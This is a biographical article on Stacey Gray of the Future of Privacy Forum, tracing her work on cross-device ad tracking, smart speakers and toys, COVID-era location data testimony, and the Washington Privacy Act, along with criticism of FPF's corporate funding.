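# Stacey Gray, privacy lawyer at the Future of Privacy Forum

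## Education, legal training and arrival at the Future of Privacy Forum

Stacey Gray is an American lawyer who works on personal data law and policy. She is Senior Director for the Center for Artificial Intelligence at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit think tank in Washington, D.C., funded by foundations and companies. She joined FPF in 2015, the year she left law school, and has worked there since. She first worked on connected devices and online advertising, then on privacy legislation, about which she testified to the Senate in 2020 and 2021. She now works on AI.

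According to an older Future of Privacy Forum staff profile, Gray's first degree was a B.S. in biology, with a specialization in biotechnology, from the University of Florida in 2010. She graduated cum laude from Georgetown University Law Center in Washington in 2015. Her speaker page at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), *Stacey Gray, AIGP, CIPP/US*, also lists a "background in biotech and coding." (The letters stand for IAPP certifications in AI governance and US privacy law.) Her later work reflects that training, and much of it explains how a phone or an advertising system handles data before turning to legal questions.

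Her legal training was in civil rights. As a student she clerked for Victor M. Glasberg & Associates, a small firm in Alexandria, Virginia, that brings civil rights suits for individuals. She also belonged to the civil rights division of Georgetown's Institute for Public Representation, a clinic where students worked on public-interest cases under experienced lawyers. Her current profile at the Future of Privacy Forum describes this work as "privacy-related civil rights litigation", while the IAPP page has only "civil rights litigation". Neither page lists any cases, so it is hard to tell how much of the work involved privacy.

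"My background is in civil rights," Gray told Andrew Blanchard-Reed, a communications fellow at the think tank, in an autumn 2016 interview for the Future of Privacy Forum's *Georgetown*. She said she had become interested in privacy through academic work on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. FPF had been taking one Georgetown graduate a year as a fellow, and Gray joined in that role in August 2015. A year later FPF made her a policy counsel, covering location and ad tracking, big data and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection). She soon began mentoring the next Georgetown fellow, Carolina Alonso.

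The move changed the kind of law she dealt with. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, but not a company that tracks a phone through a shopping mall. Limits on that kind of tracking have to come from statutes, which in the United States cover some personal data closely and some hardly at all.

### Privacy law in the United States

The United States regulates personal data by industry or type of data, an arrangement known as the sectoral approach, while most rich countries have one general law. In her written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, *Enlisting Big Data in the Fight Against Coronavirus*, Gray (2020) illustrated the result with health data. A hospital's records fall under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which has clear rules on privacy and security. Health data from a wearable device, or a precise record of a person's movements from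 a mobile app, may be just as revealing, but she described both as largely unregulated. Other sectoral laws include the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs the reports that employers, insurers and landlords use to decide whom to accept, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers financial institutions. A company that sells lists of likely motorcycle buyers to advertisers can fall outside both.

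The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, backs up the sectoral laws. Section 5 of its founding act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, so the FTC can pursue a company that breaks its own privacy promises even where no privacy statute applies. But the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It obtains an order instead, and the company can face penalties if it then breaks that order. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in July 2019, for example, was for violating a 2012 order.

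A comprehensive privacy law sets baseline rights and duties for personal data across most of the economy. Congress has never passed one, but California did in June 2018. Its statute lets residents see the data a company holds on them, have it deleted and refuse its sale. Virginia and Colorado had followed by December 2021, when Gray testified to a Senate Finance subcommittee (Gray, 2021, *Promoting Competition, Growth, and Privacy Protection in the Technology Sector*). In the autumn of 2026, more than 20 states had such laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *It's Just Math*.

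The state laws have added urgency to the two questions that negotiators in Congress have fought over longest. One is preemption, or whether federal law should override state law. A federal statute can set a minimum standard and let states demand more, or it can replace state laws. Businesses that operate nationally want a single rule. In 2019 the Center for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank that receives money from Amazon, Google and Facebook, urged Congress to "preempt a patchwork of inconsistent state laws" (The Intercept, 2019). Consumer groups respond that a single rule would probably be weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has made this argument against the SECURE Data Act, a House bill, testifying that weak rules combined with broad preemption would leave Americans worse off than having no federal law.

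The other question is the private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company that breaks the law instead of waiting for officials to act. Illinois grants one in its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. Supporters see these suits as the only enforcement that does not depend on an agency's budget, while companies fear class actions over technical violations. The two disputes are hard to separate, because a federal law that preempts the states and leaves enforcement to officials could take away rights to sue that people in Illinois already have.

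### Who pays for FPF, and how neutral it is

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) says its legislation team "does not typically support or oppose particular bills" and concentrates on explaining their practical and legal effects. Gray described the same approach in 2016, saying that FPF cared less about "taking a position" than about "getting to the right answers to important questions". She found it unusual in how much it relied on nuance and technical expertise. In *The Future of Ad Tech*, a spring 2019 interview for FPF's tenth anniversary, she said the purpose of its public comments was to try "to bridge the gaps in understanding between industry, advocates, and policymakers".

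FPF is neutral about most individual bills, but it has long supported a comprehensive federal privacy law, as Gray reminded the Senate in 2020. In June 2019 it wrote to New York's legislature in support of a well-drafted moratorium on facial recognition for security in public schools. The next month its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, called for the FTC to have stronger power to impose penalties.

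FPF's funding has been criticized from the start. The group launched in late 2008 with money from the telephone company AT&T, and its co-chairs were Polonetsky and the lawyer Christopher Wolf. Within weeks Wolf published a newspaper article that attacked Google's privacy record and recommended the example of AT&T, Time Warner Cable and Verizon. The journalist Roy Mark (2008) pointed out in *AT&T Launches Google Privacy Attack* that Wolf's law firm represented all three companies and that Wolf had disclosed neither this nor his post at FPF. Mike Zaneis, vice president for public policy at the Interactive Advertising Bureau, called FPF "a shill for their sole funder, AT&T". Polonetsky replied that Wolf's remarks did not reflect FPF's views, but this did not answer the complaint about funding. Zaneis had a stake in the dispute, since he spoke for the online advertising industry and believed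 AT&T was waging a covert war on it. The American Civil Liberties Union, which had no such stake, mocked on its blog the idea of a privacy group backed by companies that had given customers' phone records to the government without warrants.

FPF stopped having a sole funder long ago. In *Consumer Perspectives*, Polonetsky (2019) told the Senate that foundations and more than 150 companies supported FPF, and eleven months later Gray testified that the number of companies was more than 170. Company staff also advise FPF. In August 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Advisory Board* included staff from Ford, Costco and the credit bureau TransUnion, along with university professors.

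Having more donors makes FPF less dependent on any one of them, but it does not address a broader objection to corporate funding. Jeff Chester, president of the Center for Digital Democracy, told The Intercept in April 2019 that privacy groups "should not take a dime of corporate money", which he regarded as lobbying by another name, and that they should return any they had. The article was about other think tanks and did not mention FPF, but his principle plainly covers it. His objection is especially relevant to Gray's work because she deals mostly with what companies do with data.

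In 2025 opponents of state AI laws attacked FPF from the opposite side. It had been convening a working group of more than 200 state lawmakers on AI policy, and they saw it as a promoter of regulation. According to the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work*, Adam Thierer of that free-market think tank challenged Polonetsky on social media in January about FPF's part in the bills, and Polonetsky defended it as a "neutral facilitator". He gave a longer answer on February 25 in a statement on the page of the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF no longer coordinates the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* (2024). He wrote that lawmakers had set the group's agenda and that FPF had played no role in the Texas bill at issue. He also said he was proud that over 90 percent of FPF's funding came from the private sector, though Chester had seen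 corporate money as the problem. FPF would still withdraw from the group to protect its reputation for non-partisanship.

The withdrawal did not satisfy Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. Writing on April 7 as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), he told Polonetsky that a mediator can still have a point of view, and asked for records of FPF's meetings and of two federal grants. He also accused FPF of concealing its past support for President Biden's executive order on AI. His best evidence was the February 2024 announcement of the grants. Its original title described FPF as advancing the White House order, but the announcement is now titled *FPF Awarded DOE and NSF Grants to Advance Privacy Enhancing Technologies*. The more serious suggestion was that federal money had influenced FPF's work in the states, but Cruz raised it only as a question, and Polonetsky had already written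 that FPF neither sought nor received grants for that work.

Cruz named several of Gray's colleagues but not Gray, and none of these critics pointed to anything she had written. In a footnote to her 2020 testimony, Gray cautioned that its views "do not necessarily reflect" those of FPF's supporters or advisory board, and in 2021 she went slightly further and called the views her own.

### Her titles since 2015

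Gray's job titles are easy to get wrong because old biographies stay online. The FPF profile that mentions her biology degree still lists her as Senior Counsel. *Stacey Gray*, a contributor page at the national security law site Lawfare, lists her as Director of Legislative Research & Analysis, without a date. The IAPP page has Senior Director for U.S. Policy in its heading but Policy Counsel, a title from several promotions earlier, in the text below. *Stacey Gray*, a page on the business directory The Org, similarly puts the senior director title above a biography that describes her as legislative director. This suggests that she was legislative director first, though the evidence is thin.

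The Brookings Institution (2019) identified Gray as Senior Policy Counsel in the transcript of a June 2019 panel on advertising and data brokers that she moderated. She still had that title in a January 2020 by-line on the page for the Future of Privacy Forum's *A New U.S. Model for Privacy?*, but by April 9, 2020, she was testifying as Senior Counsel. She had her AI title by December 2025, the date of a surviving copy of the Future of Privacy Forum's *Staff* page.

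| Title | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Fellow | August 2015 to August 2016 | Future of Privacy Forum, autumn 2016 |
| Policy Counsel | From August 2016 | The same post; the 2019 interview has "lead Policy Counsel" |
| Senior Policy Counsel | By June 27, 2019; still in January 2020 | Brookings Institution transcript and her by-line; start uncertain |
| Senior Counsel | By April 9, 2020; still on December 7, 2021 | Gray's two Senate testimonies |
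| Director of Legislative Research & Analysis | Uncertain, probably after December 2021 | Undated Lawfare page |
| Senior Director for US Policy | Uncertain, probably after the director post | Undated IAPP page; order inferred from The Org |
| Senior Director for Artificial Intelligence | By December 2025; start uncertain | Future of Privacy Forum staff list |
| Senior Director, Center for Artificial Intelligence | By July 2026 | Future of Privacy Forum profile; probably the same post in new wording |

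Gray was already leading FPF's work on federal and state privacy legislation as Senior Counsel, before her title included the word "legislative". Tatiana Rice has since taken over that work. FPF's December 2025 staff list has Rice as Senior Director for U.S. Legislation and Matthew Reisman as Vice President for U.S. Policy.

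## Connected devices and online advertising, 2015 to 2019

Gray's first subject at FPF was a problem that smartphones had created for advertisers: people were going online with several devices, but the usual way of tracking them worked in only one browser at a time. *Cross Device* (Polonetsky and Gray, 2015) explained how ad tech companies were getting around this. Ad tech is the technology that uses data about people or their devices to select, deliver and measure online advertising. Polonetsky and Gray filed the paper with the FTC in October 2015, two months after Gray arrived, ahead of a workshop on the subject. Its opening pages adapt a 2012 article by Polonetsky and Christopher Wolf, so not all of the argument is Gray's.

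### How companies follow one person across devices

A cookie is a short string of text that a website stores in a browser. When someone first visits a site, its server returns the page with an instruction to save a string, such as 12345. The browser sends that string with each later request to the site, and the server looks up whatever it has recorded under 12345, such as the ads the visitor clicked or the items in her shopping cart. If she clears her cookies, the server issues a new string at the next request and treats her as a new visitor.

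Lou Montulli of Netscape devised the cookie in the 1990s so that a site could remember its own visitors, but advertisers soon used it to track browsers across sites. A news page usually loads ads from other companies' servers, and each of those companies can set its own cookie, known as a third-party cookie. An ad network with ads on thousands of sites gets the same cookie back from all of them and can record which of those sites the browser has visited. Companies use these records to choose ads, count visitors, limit how often someone sees the same pop-up and find out which ads lead to sales. Polonetsky and Gray thought a tiny banner ad could hardly compete with a television commercial, except that advertisers could measure its effects precisely.

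All of this depends on a person using only one browser on one device. A phone's browser has its own cookies, and mobile apps cannot store cookies. App makers at first relied on permanent hardware identifiers, until complaints from privacy advocates led Apple and Google to add advertising IDs that users can reset to their phone operating systems. Apple's Safari, which had 39 percent of mobile browsing in September 2015, blocked third-party cookies.

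Suppose a woman shops for running shoes on her laptop, and an ad network stores a cookie with the ID 12345 in her browser. Later she opens a weather app on her phone, and the app sends the same network the phone's advertising ID, A77. The network has two records but nothing to show that they belong to the same person.

Deterministic matching connects them through something she has told both companies, usually an email address. The shoe shop and the weather app each run her address through a hash function, which turns it into a string that looks random but is always the same for the same address. The shop sends a matching company the hash along with cookie 12345, and the app sends the hash along with A77. The hashes match, so the company links the two records without seeing her address, but the network still learns that 12345 and A77 belong to the same woman. Google and Facebook can match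 devices more easily because people log in to them on both.

Probabilistic matching needs no login. If a person's laptop and phone use the same home Wi-Fi router, they share an internet address, and both may come on at about the same time every evening. A system uses many signals like these to estimate how likely it is that one person uses both devices. A roommate's phone would use the same router, but perhaps at different times. Polonetsky and Gray gave 90 percent as an example of the confidence level a matching system might offer. If that figure were accurate, one link in ten would still connect devices used by different people. Deterministic matching is more reliable but misses anyone who never logs in or gives an address, so many companies used both.

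Once the devices are linked, shoe ads can follow her from the laptop to the phone. If an app also reports the phone's location, the network can tell the shop whether the laptop ad led her to visit.

Polonetsky and Gray reported that people had few effective ways to avoid being tracked across devices. Deleting cookies had once been a strong defense, but it did not stop companies from linking devices through a hashed email address or a shared router. The industry had not settled what opting out should mean once devices were linked. If someone opted out on a laptop, some companies would break its link to the person's phone, others would keep the link and only stop the targeted ads, and some would apply the choice to the laptop alone. Very few companies honored Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks sites not to track the user.

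The two authors set out the views of advertisers and privacy advocates but proposed no rule. They took a side only on fraud prevention and security, where they thought device matching "should be non-controversial". By contrast, the Center for Digital Democracy, Jeff Chester's group, cited cross-device tracking as an example of "growing threats to consumer privacy". The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), an industry program that writes rules for advertisers, issued guidance on linked devices on the day of the FTC workshop, according to JD Supra's *The FTC and DAA Set Their Sights on Cross-Device Tracking*.

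### Microphones and toys in the home

Gray alone wrote *Always On* (2016), which FPF released with the accounting firm Ernst & Young. In 2015, EPIC had complained to the FTC that Samsung's voice-controlled televisions were "always on", in breach of federal wiretap law. Samsung replied that the televisions sent audio only after the user pressed a button. Gray thought the phrase "always on" grouped together devices that handle sound in very different ways, and she sorted them by what starts the recording.

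| Type of device | When it sends audio to a server | Gray's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Manually activated | After the user presses a button or flips a switch | Samsung and LG televisions, the Hello Barbie doll |
| Speech activated | After it detects a wake phrase, and then only for a short time | Amazon Echo, iPhone 6S |
| Always on | Continuously, until someone turns it off | Home security cameras, baby monitors |

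Speech-activated devices are the difficult case because their microphones must work before anyone addresses them. Gray explained that low-power chips, which manufacturers began to add around 2008, let a device analyze a few seconds of sound at a time and then record over them. The sound stays on the device until the chip detects the wake phrase. The device then sends audio to a company's server, where software turns the speech into text. This account assumes that the device works as intended. Gray mentioned a radio report about the Echo that had set off Echos in listeners' homes, and she left hacking outside the scope of the paper. She had also argued against the label "always-on," but Stanley (2017) used it in *The Privacy Threat From Always-On Microphones Like the Amazon Echo*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union.

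She found that the law protected voice data in some settings but left gaps in others. Much depended on whether a company used a recording to work out what someone had said or to identify the speaker by voice. Most devices then on sale did not try to identify speakers, and Gray warned that companies adding this feature would have to deal with biometric privacy laws, the broadest of which were in Illinois and Texas. Federal law allows someone to record a private conversation if one party consents, but she counted twelve states that required everyone's consent, two of them only for phone calls. The owner of a home camera could therefore break the law by recording a guest.

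Gray returned to the Fourth Amendment in a passage on the home. Courts have traditionally given the home special protection against government searches. Under the third-party doctrine, however, people generally lose constitutional protection for information they share with a company, and a smart speaker sends speech from the home to a company's server. Gray thought courts might be unable to reconcile the two principles, so it mattered whether a device processed speech itself or sent it to a server. Nine months later, Stanley wrote about a police warrant in Arkansas for audio from a man's Echo. Because the police had sought a warrant, the request did not settle whether they needed one.

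The rest of the paper advised manufacturers. Few people expected a television to listen to them, so Gray favored asking buyers to turn the feature on, as Samsung did. An Echo could reasonably arrive with its microphone on, because people bought it for voice control. She recommended physical mute buttons, lights that show when a device is recording and a way to delete all of one's recordings at once. Hello Barbie failed on deletion because parents had to remove their child's recordings one by one. Gray also said that companies offering only speech-to-text should not analyze the audio to identify the speaker. Her suggestions were sensible, but manufacturers could legally ignore most of them.

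Toys differed from other connected devices because a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), already required companies to get a parent's permission before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. In a December 2016 article for the IAPP, Gray explained that whether COPPA applied to a toy depended largely on whether it connected to the internet. A doll that responds to speech using only its own chip may raise questions about child development, but it sends no data to anyone. The article drew on *Kids & The Connected Home* (2016), a white paper by the Future of Privacy Forum and the Family Online Safety Institute. *Kids & The Connected Home* concluded that COPPA almost certainly covered connected toys already, and the FTC later took the same view. The paper also identified a gap in the law, which did not apply to general household devices that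 serve the whole family.

Gray's main complaint was that parents might learn what a toy collected only after they had bought it and set it up, because COPPA was a law for websites and required no privacy notice in shops. She proposed a notice on the box, much like "Batteries sold separately". One of her sample texts began, "Parents, this toy will require your permission to use your child's information". She also wanted toys to light up or make a sound when they sent data, and she asked companies to commission independent security audits, encrypt what toys transmit and stop giving every toy the same default password.

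Research on two of the toys she discussed supports the case for clearer signals. Saraf, Cakmak and Roesner, with colleagues at the University of Washington, watched parents and children use Hello Barbie and the CogniToys Dino and then interviewed them. The children often did not realize that other people might hear what they told the toy.

### Self-regulation and its critics

The industry's own codes largely governed American online advertising in these years, apart from rules for children's data and a few other special cases. The DAA had one code, and the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), an association of ad tech companies, had another, dating from 2000. In 2016 a proposal from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) raised the question of whether a regulator should follow these codes or go beyond them.

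The FCC wanted internet service providers to get customers' opt-in consent before using most of their data. Its chairman, Tom Wheeler, argued that a provider can see everywhere a customer goes online, while a website's owner can see only that site's visitors. Polonetsky, Verdi and Gray (2016) replied in *Protecting the Privacy of Customers of Broadband and Other Telecommunications Services* that this argument misunderstood the market. Using a browser tool that displays hidden connections, they found 29 third parties when they visited the health site WebMD, and a total of 133 after five sites. They argued that strict rules for providers alone would shut providers out of the advertising business while everyone else kept tracking.

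They also objected that the FCC's draft definition of personal data exempted little except aggregate statistics. The three authors wanted the definition to recognize degrees of identifiability, with lighter rules for pseudonymous data, in which a code replaces the name. Under their proposal, providers could use such data to track people across devices if they offered an effective opt-out, limited how long they kept the data and reviewed its use for discrimination. For sensitive data, they proposed that companies, advocates and technical experts negotiate rules in talks run by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Protecting the Privacy of Customers of Broadband and Other Telecommunications Services*, FTC staff agreed in part and advised the FCC to cover only data that someone could "reasonably"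 link to a person.

The filing's position suited internet providers, including AT&T, which had funded FPF's launch. EPIC answered that customers' information belonged to the customers, and that providers had not yet shown how they would de-identify it or why customers would benefit. The Consumer Federation of America and its allies criticized negotiated rules. They had taken part in NTIA talks and thought consensus on broadband privacy would be impossible, because companies had "no incentive" to change profitable practices unless required to by law or regulation.

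Polonetsky, Verdi and Gray acknowledged that many companies went on tracking people who had opted out, and that the industry stored opt-outs in cookies, so people who cleared their cookies lost their opt-outs. The codes had some successes. The Better Business Bureau had recently brought cases against three app makers under the DAA's rules, and all three changed their practices. The codes also required opt-in consent for precise location data. Still, sixteen years after the first NAI code, people who wanted to avoid tracking had no dependable way to do so.

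Wheeler narrowed his plan in October 2016 to require opt-in consent only for sensitive data. But he counted all web browsing and app history as sensitive, which the Free State Foundation complained about in *The FCC's Privacy Proposal Would Still Harm Consumers* (2016). So the advertising uses at the center of the dispute would still need opt-in consent. The FCC adopted rules that month, and Congress repealed them in 2017.

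By spring 2019 Gray thought the main question about ad tech was how governments would regulate it. In her anniversary interview with the Future of Privacy Forum, she described smartphones as the biggest change of the previous decade. The old arguments had been about cookies on desktop computers. Advertisers still wanted to show ads and find out whether they worked, but now they also wanted to reach a particular person at the right time and place, and to connect what people did online with what they did in shops. Self-regulation had prevailed "for a long time", but European regulators were starting to enforce their general privacy law against ad tech, and California's privacy law would take effect the next year.

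She also predicted that digital billboards that use cameras and AI to analyze passers-by would become more common over the next five to ten years. She thought publishers would try new sources of income such as micropayments, and worried that only richer people might be able to afford quality news. She expected more regulation too, and that prediction has held up best, as state privacy laws have spread. Third-party cookies have lasted longer than the phrase "rise and fall" in the 2015 paper might have suggested. Google dropped its plan to remove them from Chrome, and Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, announced that the company would also retire most of the intended replacements.

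Gray still saw a use for industry codes alongside the law. In *NAI's 2020 Code of Conduct Expands Self-Regulation for Ad Tech Providers* (June 2019), Harris, Gray and Richards welcomed a revision that extended the NAI's rules to smart TV viewing and to ads based on offline records such as loyalty cards. Members would need opt-in consent to use a device's camera or microphone, and could no longer let advertising data influence decisions about tenants or school admissions. They also found weaknesses in the code. For example, members had to disclose audience categories such as "Republican", but a campaign could get around this by targeting "gun owners". Overall, they saw "major steps in the right direction" and thought self-regulation could go further than existing law and help shape new legislation.

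In 2025 the NAI replaced that code with a framework that requires members to offer an opt-out from data processing only where a law does, according to MediaPost's *NAI Scraps Privacy Code, Offers Framework Instead*. Its chief executive, Leigh Freund, said the group "didn't want to be a 51st state law". Her concern about duplication was reasonable, since many states had their own rules by then. But MediaPost noted that the laws in Tennessee, Iowa and Indiana do not appear to let people refuse ads based on pseudonymous data. Gray and her co-authors had wanted lighter rules for such data in 2016, but only with an effective opt-out. The NAI no longer requires its members to offer one in those three states, which is consistent with the consumer groups' argument about incentives.

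## Location data and privacy legislation, 2020 to 2024

In the spring of 2020, health officials wanted location data because phone records might show who had been near someone with COVID-19 and whether people were staying at home. The Senate Commerce Committee held a "paper hearing" on the subject on April 9, which the Hunton Privacy Blog (2020) described as an exchange of written statements that the committee posted online. Gray was one of seven witnesses. Four of the seven represented businesses, including Leigh Freund of the NAI. Gray's *Answers to Questions Submitted by Members of the Senate Committee on Commerce* (2020) followed on April 15 and covered 43 of the senators' 50 questions.

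### Accuracy, precision and representativeness

Gray told the committee to ask first whether location data would help with a real public health need, and said nobody should use it if it would not. In her testimony, she also distinguished three properties that people often confuse.

Accuracy is how close a reported position is to the phone's true position. GPS is less accurate indoors and among tall buildings. Precision is how finely the measurement is expressed, which for latitude and longitude means the number of decimal places. An app can report a position to five decimal places, or about four feet, and still put the phone on the wrong block. Representativeness is whether the people in the data resemble the population. Gray's example was Street Bump, an app that a city released to find potholes. Richer residents downloaded it more often, so it reported a disproportionate number of potholes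 in their neighborhoods and could have drawn repair crews away from poorer ones. Phone data that leaves out old or poor people could similarly misdirect medical supplies.

Precision also matters for privacy law, because location data becomes sensitive once it can single out a person or device. Gray put that point at around two decimal places of latitude and longitude. A hundredth of a degree of latitude is about 3,650 feet, so rounding to the nearest hundredth can move a point north or south by up to about 1,820 feet. That distance falls between the cut-offs in two proposals she cited in a footnote, a draft House of Representatives bill that used a radius of 1,640 feet and a California ballot initiative that used 1,850 feet.

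At the latitude of Philadelphia, a hundredth of a degree of longitude is about 2,800 feet, so latitude and longitude given to two decimal places locate a phone within a box of 0.37 square miles. That is similar in size to the House draft's circle, which covers 0.30 square miles, and California's, which covers 0.39. A third decimal place in both coordinates would shrink the box to a hundredth of its area, small enough to fit well inside either circle.

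A fixed radius is easy for companies to apply, but it protects people unequally. Gray pointed out that a rough location can identify someone in a remote area but would reveal little about a person in Times Square. California voters approved the initiative that November, with the 1,850-foot radius.

### Who holds the data

Gray described four kinds of company that have phone location data. Their data differs in quality and in how easily it can be linked to a named person.

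| Holder | How it locates a phone | Gray's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cell phone carriers | The phone connects to nearby towers | Covers many people, with account names, but probably too coarse for contact tracing |
| Operating system providers (Apple, Google) | The phone combines GPS, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cell signals | Covers many people and can be much more accurate |
| Apps and their partners | The user gives permission, and outside companies' code in the app may collect the location too | Usually has a device identifier instead of a name; potentially accurate, but quality can fall when other companies reuse it |
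| Location analytics companies | Sensors in shops, airports and stadiums pick up Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals | Can be highly accurate and precise, depending on the sensors |

Some of the worst data came from online ad auctions, in which apps send out information about a phone to attract bids. Ad tech companies had a lot of data to offer in 2020, and Gray warned officials against "availability bias", the temptation to rely on whatever data is at hand.

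She also objected to the industry's habit of calling location records "anonymous" when they had a device identifier in place of a name. If a phone is at one address at night and another on weekdays, those are probably its owner's home and workplace. In written testimony to the committee, Michelle Richardson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, cited a study of 15 months of phone location data from 1.5 million people, in which four points were enough to single out 95 percent of them.

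De-identification means changing data so that it can no longer reasonably be linked to a person. Gray treated it as a matter of degree. A company can blur or delete the points around homes and workplaces, restrict access by contract, or add random errors. It can also publish only totals for groups above a certain size. Gray thought such totals could "almost certainly" help health officials safely if the underlying data was good and the groups were not too small.

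### Her recommendations

Gray made five main recommendations, drawing on a workshop that FPF had held in March with ethicists, scholars, officials and companies. She said technology companies should follow the lead of public health experts and let them decide what data they needed. She also recommended that companies be open about what they shared, have a lawful basis for sharing it, use privacy-enhancing technologies such as processing data on the phone itself, and assess the risks before they began.

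Her fifth recommendation was purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one stated purpose may not be freely used for another. She thought health officials should first decide what outcome they wanted and then receive only the data needed for it, rather than a mass of individual records to search. Because it is "difficult to discontinue practices started in an emergency", she wanted organizations to plan from the start how they would end them. They might delete individual records after the pandemic and keep only statistics for research. She did not think any type of data should be off limits merely because it was sensitive. Data on race and health could show whether the virus was affecting some groups more severely.

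When Senator Ed Markey asked about transparency, Gray described "a concerning trend" of government bodies buying supposedly anonymous location data or demanding it as a condition of local permits. She cited a Wall Street Journal report that federal agencies had used phone location data for immigration enforcement. In her view, using data that people had given to a weather app to build histories of their movements violated both fundamental rights and the principle of purpose limitation. Her interest in privacy had begun with the limits on government searches, and she was now addressing a case in which the government could buy the data it wanted.

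Most of Gray's recommendations depended on voluntary compliance. She acknowledged that Americans generally had no right to have their pandemic data deleted. California's right of deletion was an exception, but it did not apply to government agencies.

### Whether privacy and effectiveness conflict

Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, asked witnesses whether the most effective health measures had to weaken privacy. Gray called this "a false trade-off". She argued that an app that warns people about infections works only if many people install it, and that they will not install an app they distrust.

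Later in the same answer, Gray conceded that making data less identifiable often makes it less useful. Her example was differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. The amount of noise depends on a "privacy budget", usually written ε. A higher ε makes the results more accurate but weakens privacy. For a simple count, a standard version of the method produces an average error of 1/ε, or ten people if ε is 0.1. That hardly matters in a county where 6,000 people stayed at home, but it is half the count in a village where 20 did.

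Gray argued that the usefulness of data depends on the purpose. Someone studying travel across a whole county does not need individual records. This is correct, but her other answers include purposes for which limiting or altering the data does make it less useful. She wrote that noise can hide bias in a dataset, that understanding racial disparities in deaths "is only possible with the collection of sensitive data", and that in rural communities "additional data may be necessary".

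Contact tracing is harder to do while protecting privacy because it has to reach particular people. Gray supported DP-3T, a European design that uses Bluetooth and does not record people's locations. Each phone broadcasts random codes that change frequently, and nearby phones store the codes they receive. When a user tests positive, the system publishes the codes their phone has broadcast. Every other phone checks these against its stored codes and warns its owner if there is a match, so no central server has a record of who met whom.

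Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubted that voluntary apps would work. Replying to Wicker in *Questions Submitted by Members of the Senate Committee on Commerce*, Calo (2020) wrote that effective surveillance of individuals "will inevitably involve some trade offs". An app could not warn its user about an infected person who had not installed it, or who had no symptoms and did not know to report anything. Users might also lie, and Calo imagined a political operative falsely reporting an infection to keep people away from a polling place. He noted that the countries that had contained the virus had combined technology with widespread testing, tracing by health officials and mandatory quarantine.

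Richardson (2020), in *Questions Submitted by Members of the Senate Committee on Commerce*, agreed with Gray on the principle, calling it "not a tradeoff we need to accept". She added that collecting too much data can obscure the useful data. But she cautioned that there was "no reliable data" on whether tracing apps worked, because countries had introduced them alongside testing and quarantines. She also feared that employers or landlords might come to expect people to use a voluntary app.

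Gray compared two Israeli contact-tracing programs when there was little evidence of how well either worked. The security service, Shin Bet, used phone network data to find people who had been near an infected person, and nobody could opt out. The health ministry offered a voluntary app, HaMagen, which 1.4 million people had adopted, a quarter of the ministry's target. Gray preferred the app, but she reported only how many people had it and gave no evidence that it had found infections. The Richardson testimony included Shin Bet's statement that its program had led to the isolation of more than 500 people who later tested positive, though a security agency's account of its own success is weak evidence.

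Gray's phrase "false trade-off" therefore fits statistics about large populations well, but when applied to contact tracing in April 2020, it expressed a hope. She did qualify it, warning that tracing apps needed enough users and enough tests, and that people might trust the apps too much. She and Calo also disagreed less than their answers to Wicker suggest. Calo welcomed Google's aggregated reports on people's movements and, like Gray, wanted agencies to collect only what they needed for a stated purpose.

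### The Washington Privacy Act

Earlier that year Gray had worked on a state bill that contained several of the protections she would recommend to the Senate. Senator Reuven Carlyle introduced the new Washington Privacy Act on January 13, 2020. That day, Sanderson, Ringrose and Gray (2020) explained in *It's Raining Privacy Bills* that the bill would give residents rights that matched and exceeded California's, and would impose duties on businesses that no US privacy law yet contained. In a statement from the Future of Privacy Forum, Polonetsky called the bill "the most comprehensive state privacy legislation proposed to date" and praised its rules on purpose limitation and risk assessment.

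A month later, in *Comparison of the proposed 2020 Washington Privacy Act (SSB-6281)*, Gray, Sanderson and Ringrose (2020) compared the bill with the European Union's general privacy law, the California statute and ballot initiative, and Washington's failed 2019 bill. The features they compared included the treatment of pseudonymous data, facial recognition rules, preemption and enforcement.

In *Close to the Finish Line*, Gray and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna argued that the bill offered much more than California's law, especially in requiring opt-in consent for sensitive data. They wrote that legislators "may miss an important opportunity to lead the nation" if they did not pass a comprehensive law in 2020. The Future of Privacy Forum had described its position on the 2019 version as "neutral". The later article did not formally endorse the new bill, but it left little doubt that Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna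 wanted it to pass.

Opponents thought the bill was too weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called it "a weak, token effort" and took the support of big technology companies as a bad sign. EFF also accused industry lobbyists of promoting it to other states as a template, so that legislators could appear to regulate companies without changing how those companies made money.

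The bill failed because the two chambers could not agree on who could enforce it. The Senate passed it almost unanimously on February 14, leaving enforcement to the state attorney general. House members wanted people to be able to sue. Their proposal had penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, or $100,000 for intentional ones, according to Akin Gump's *Washington State Lawmakers Divided Over Private Right of Action and Other Relief* (2020). In March a House committee amended the Senate bill to treat a violation as a breach of the state's consumer protection law, which already allowed private suits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Focus on the Proposed Washington Privacy Act* (2020) identified this as by far the most significant difference between the two versions. The session ended that month without an agreement.

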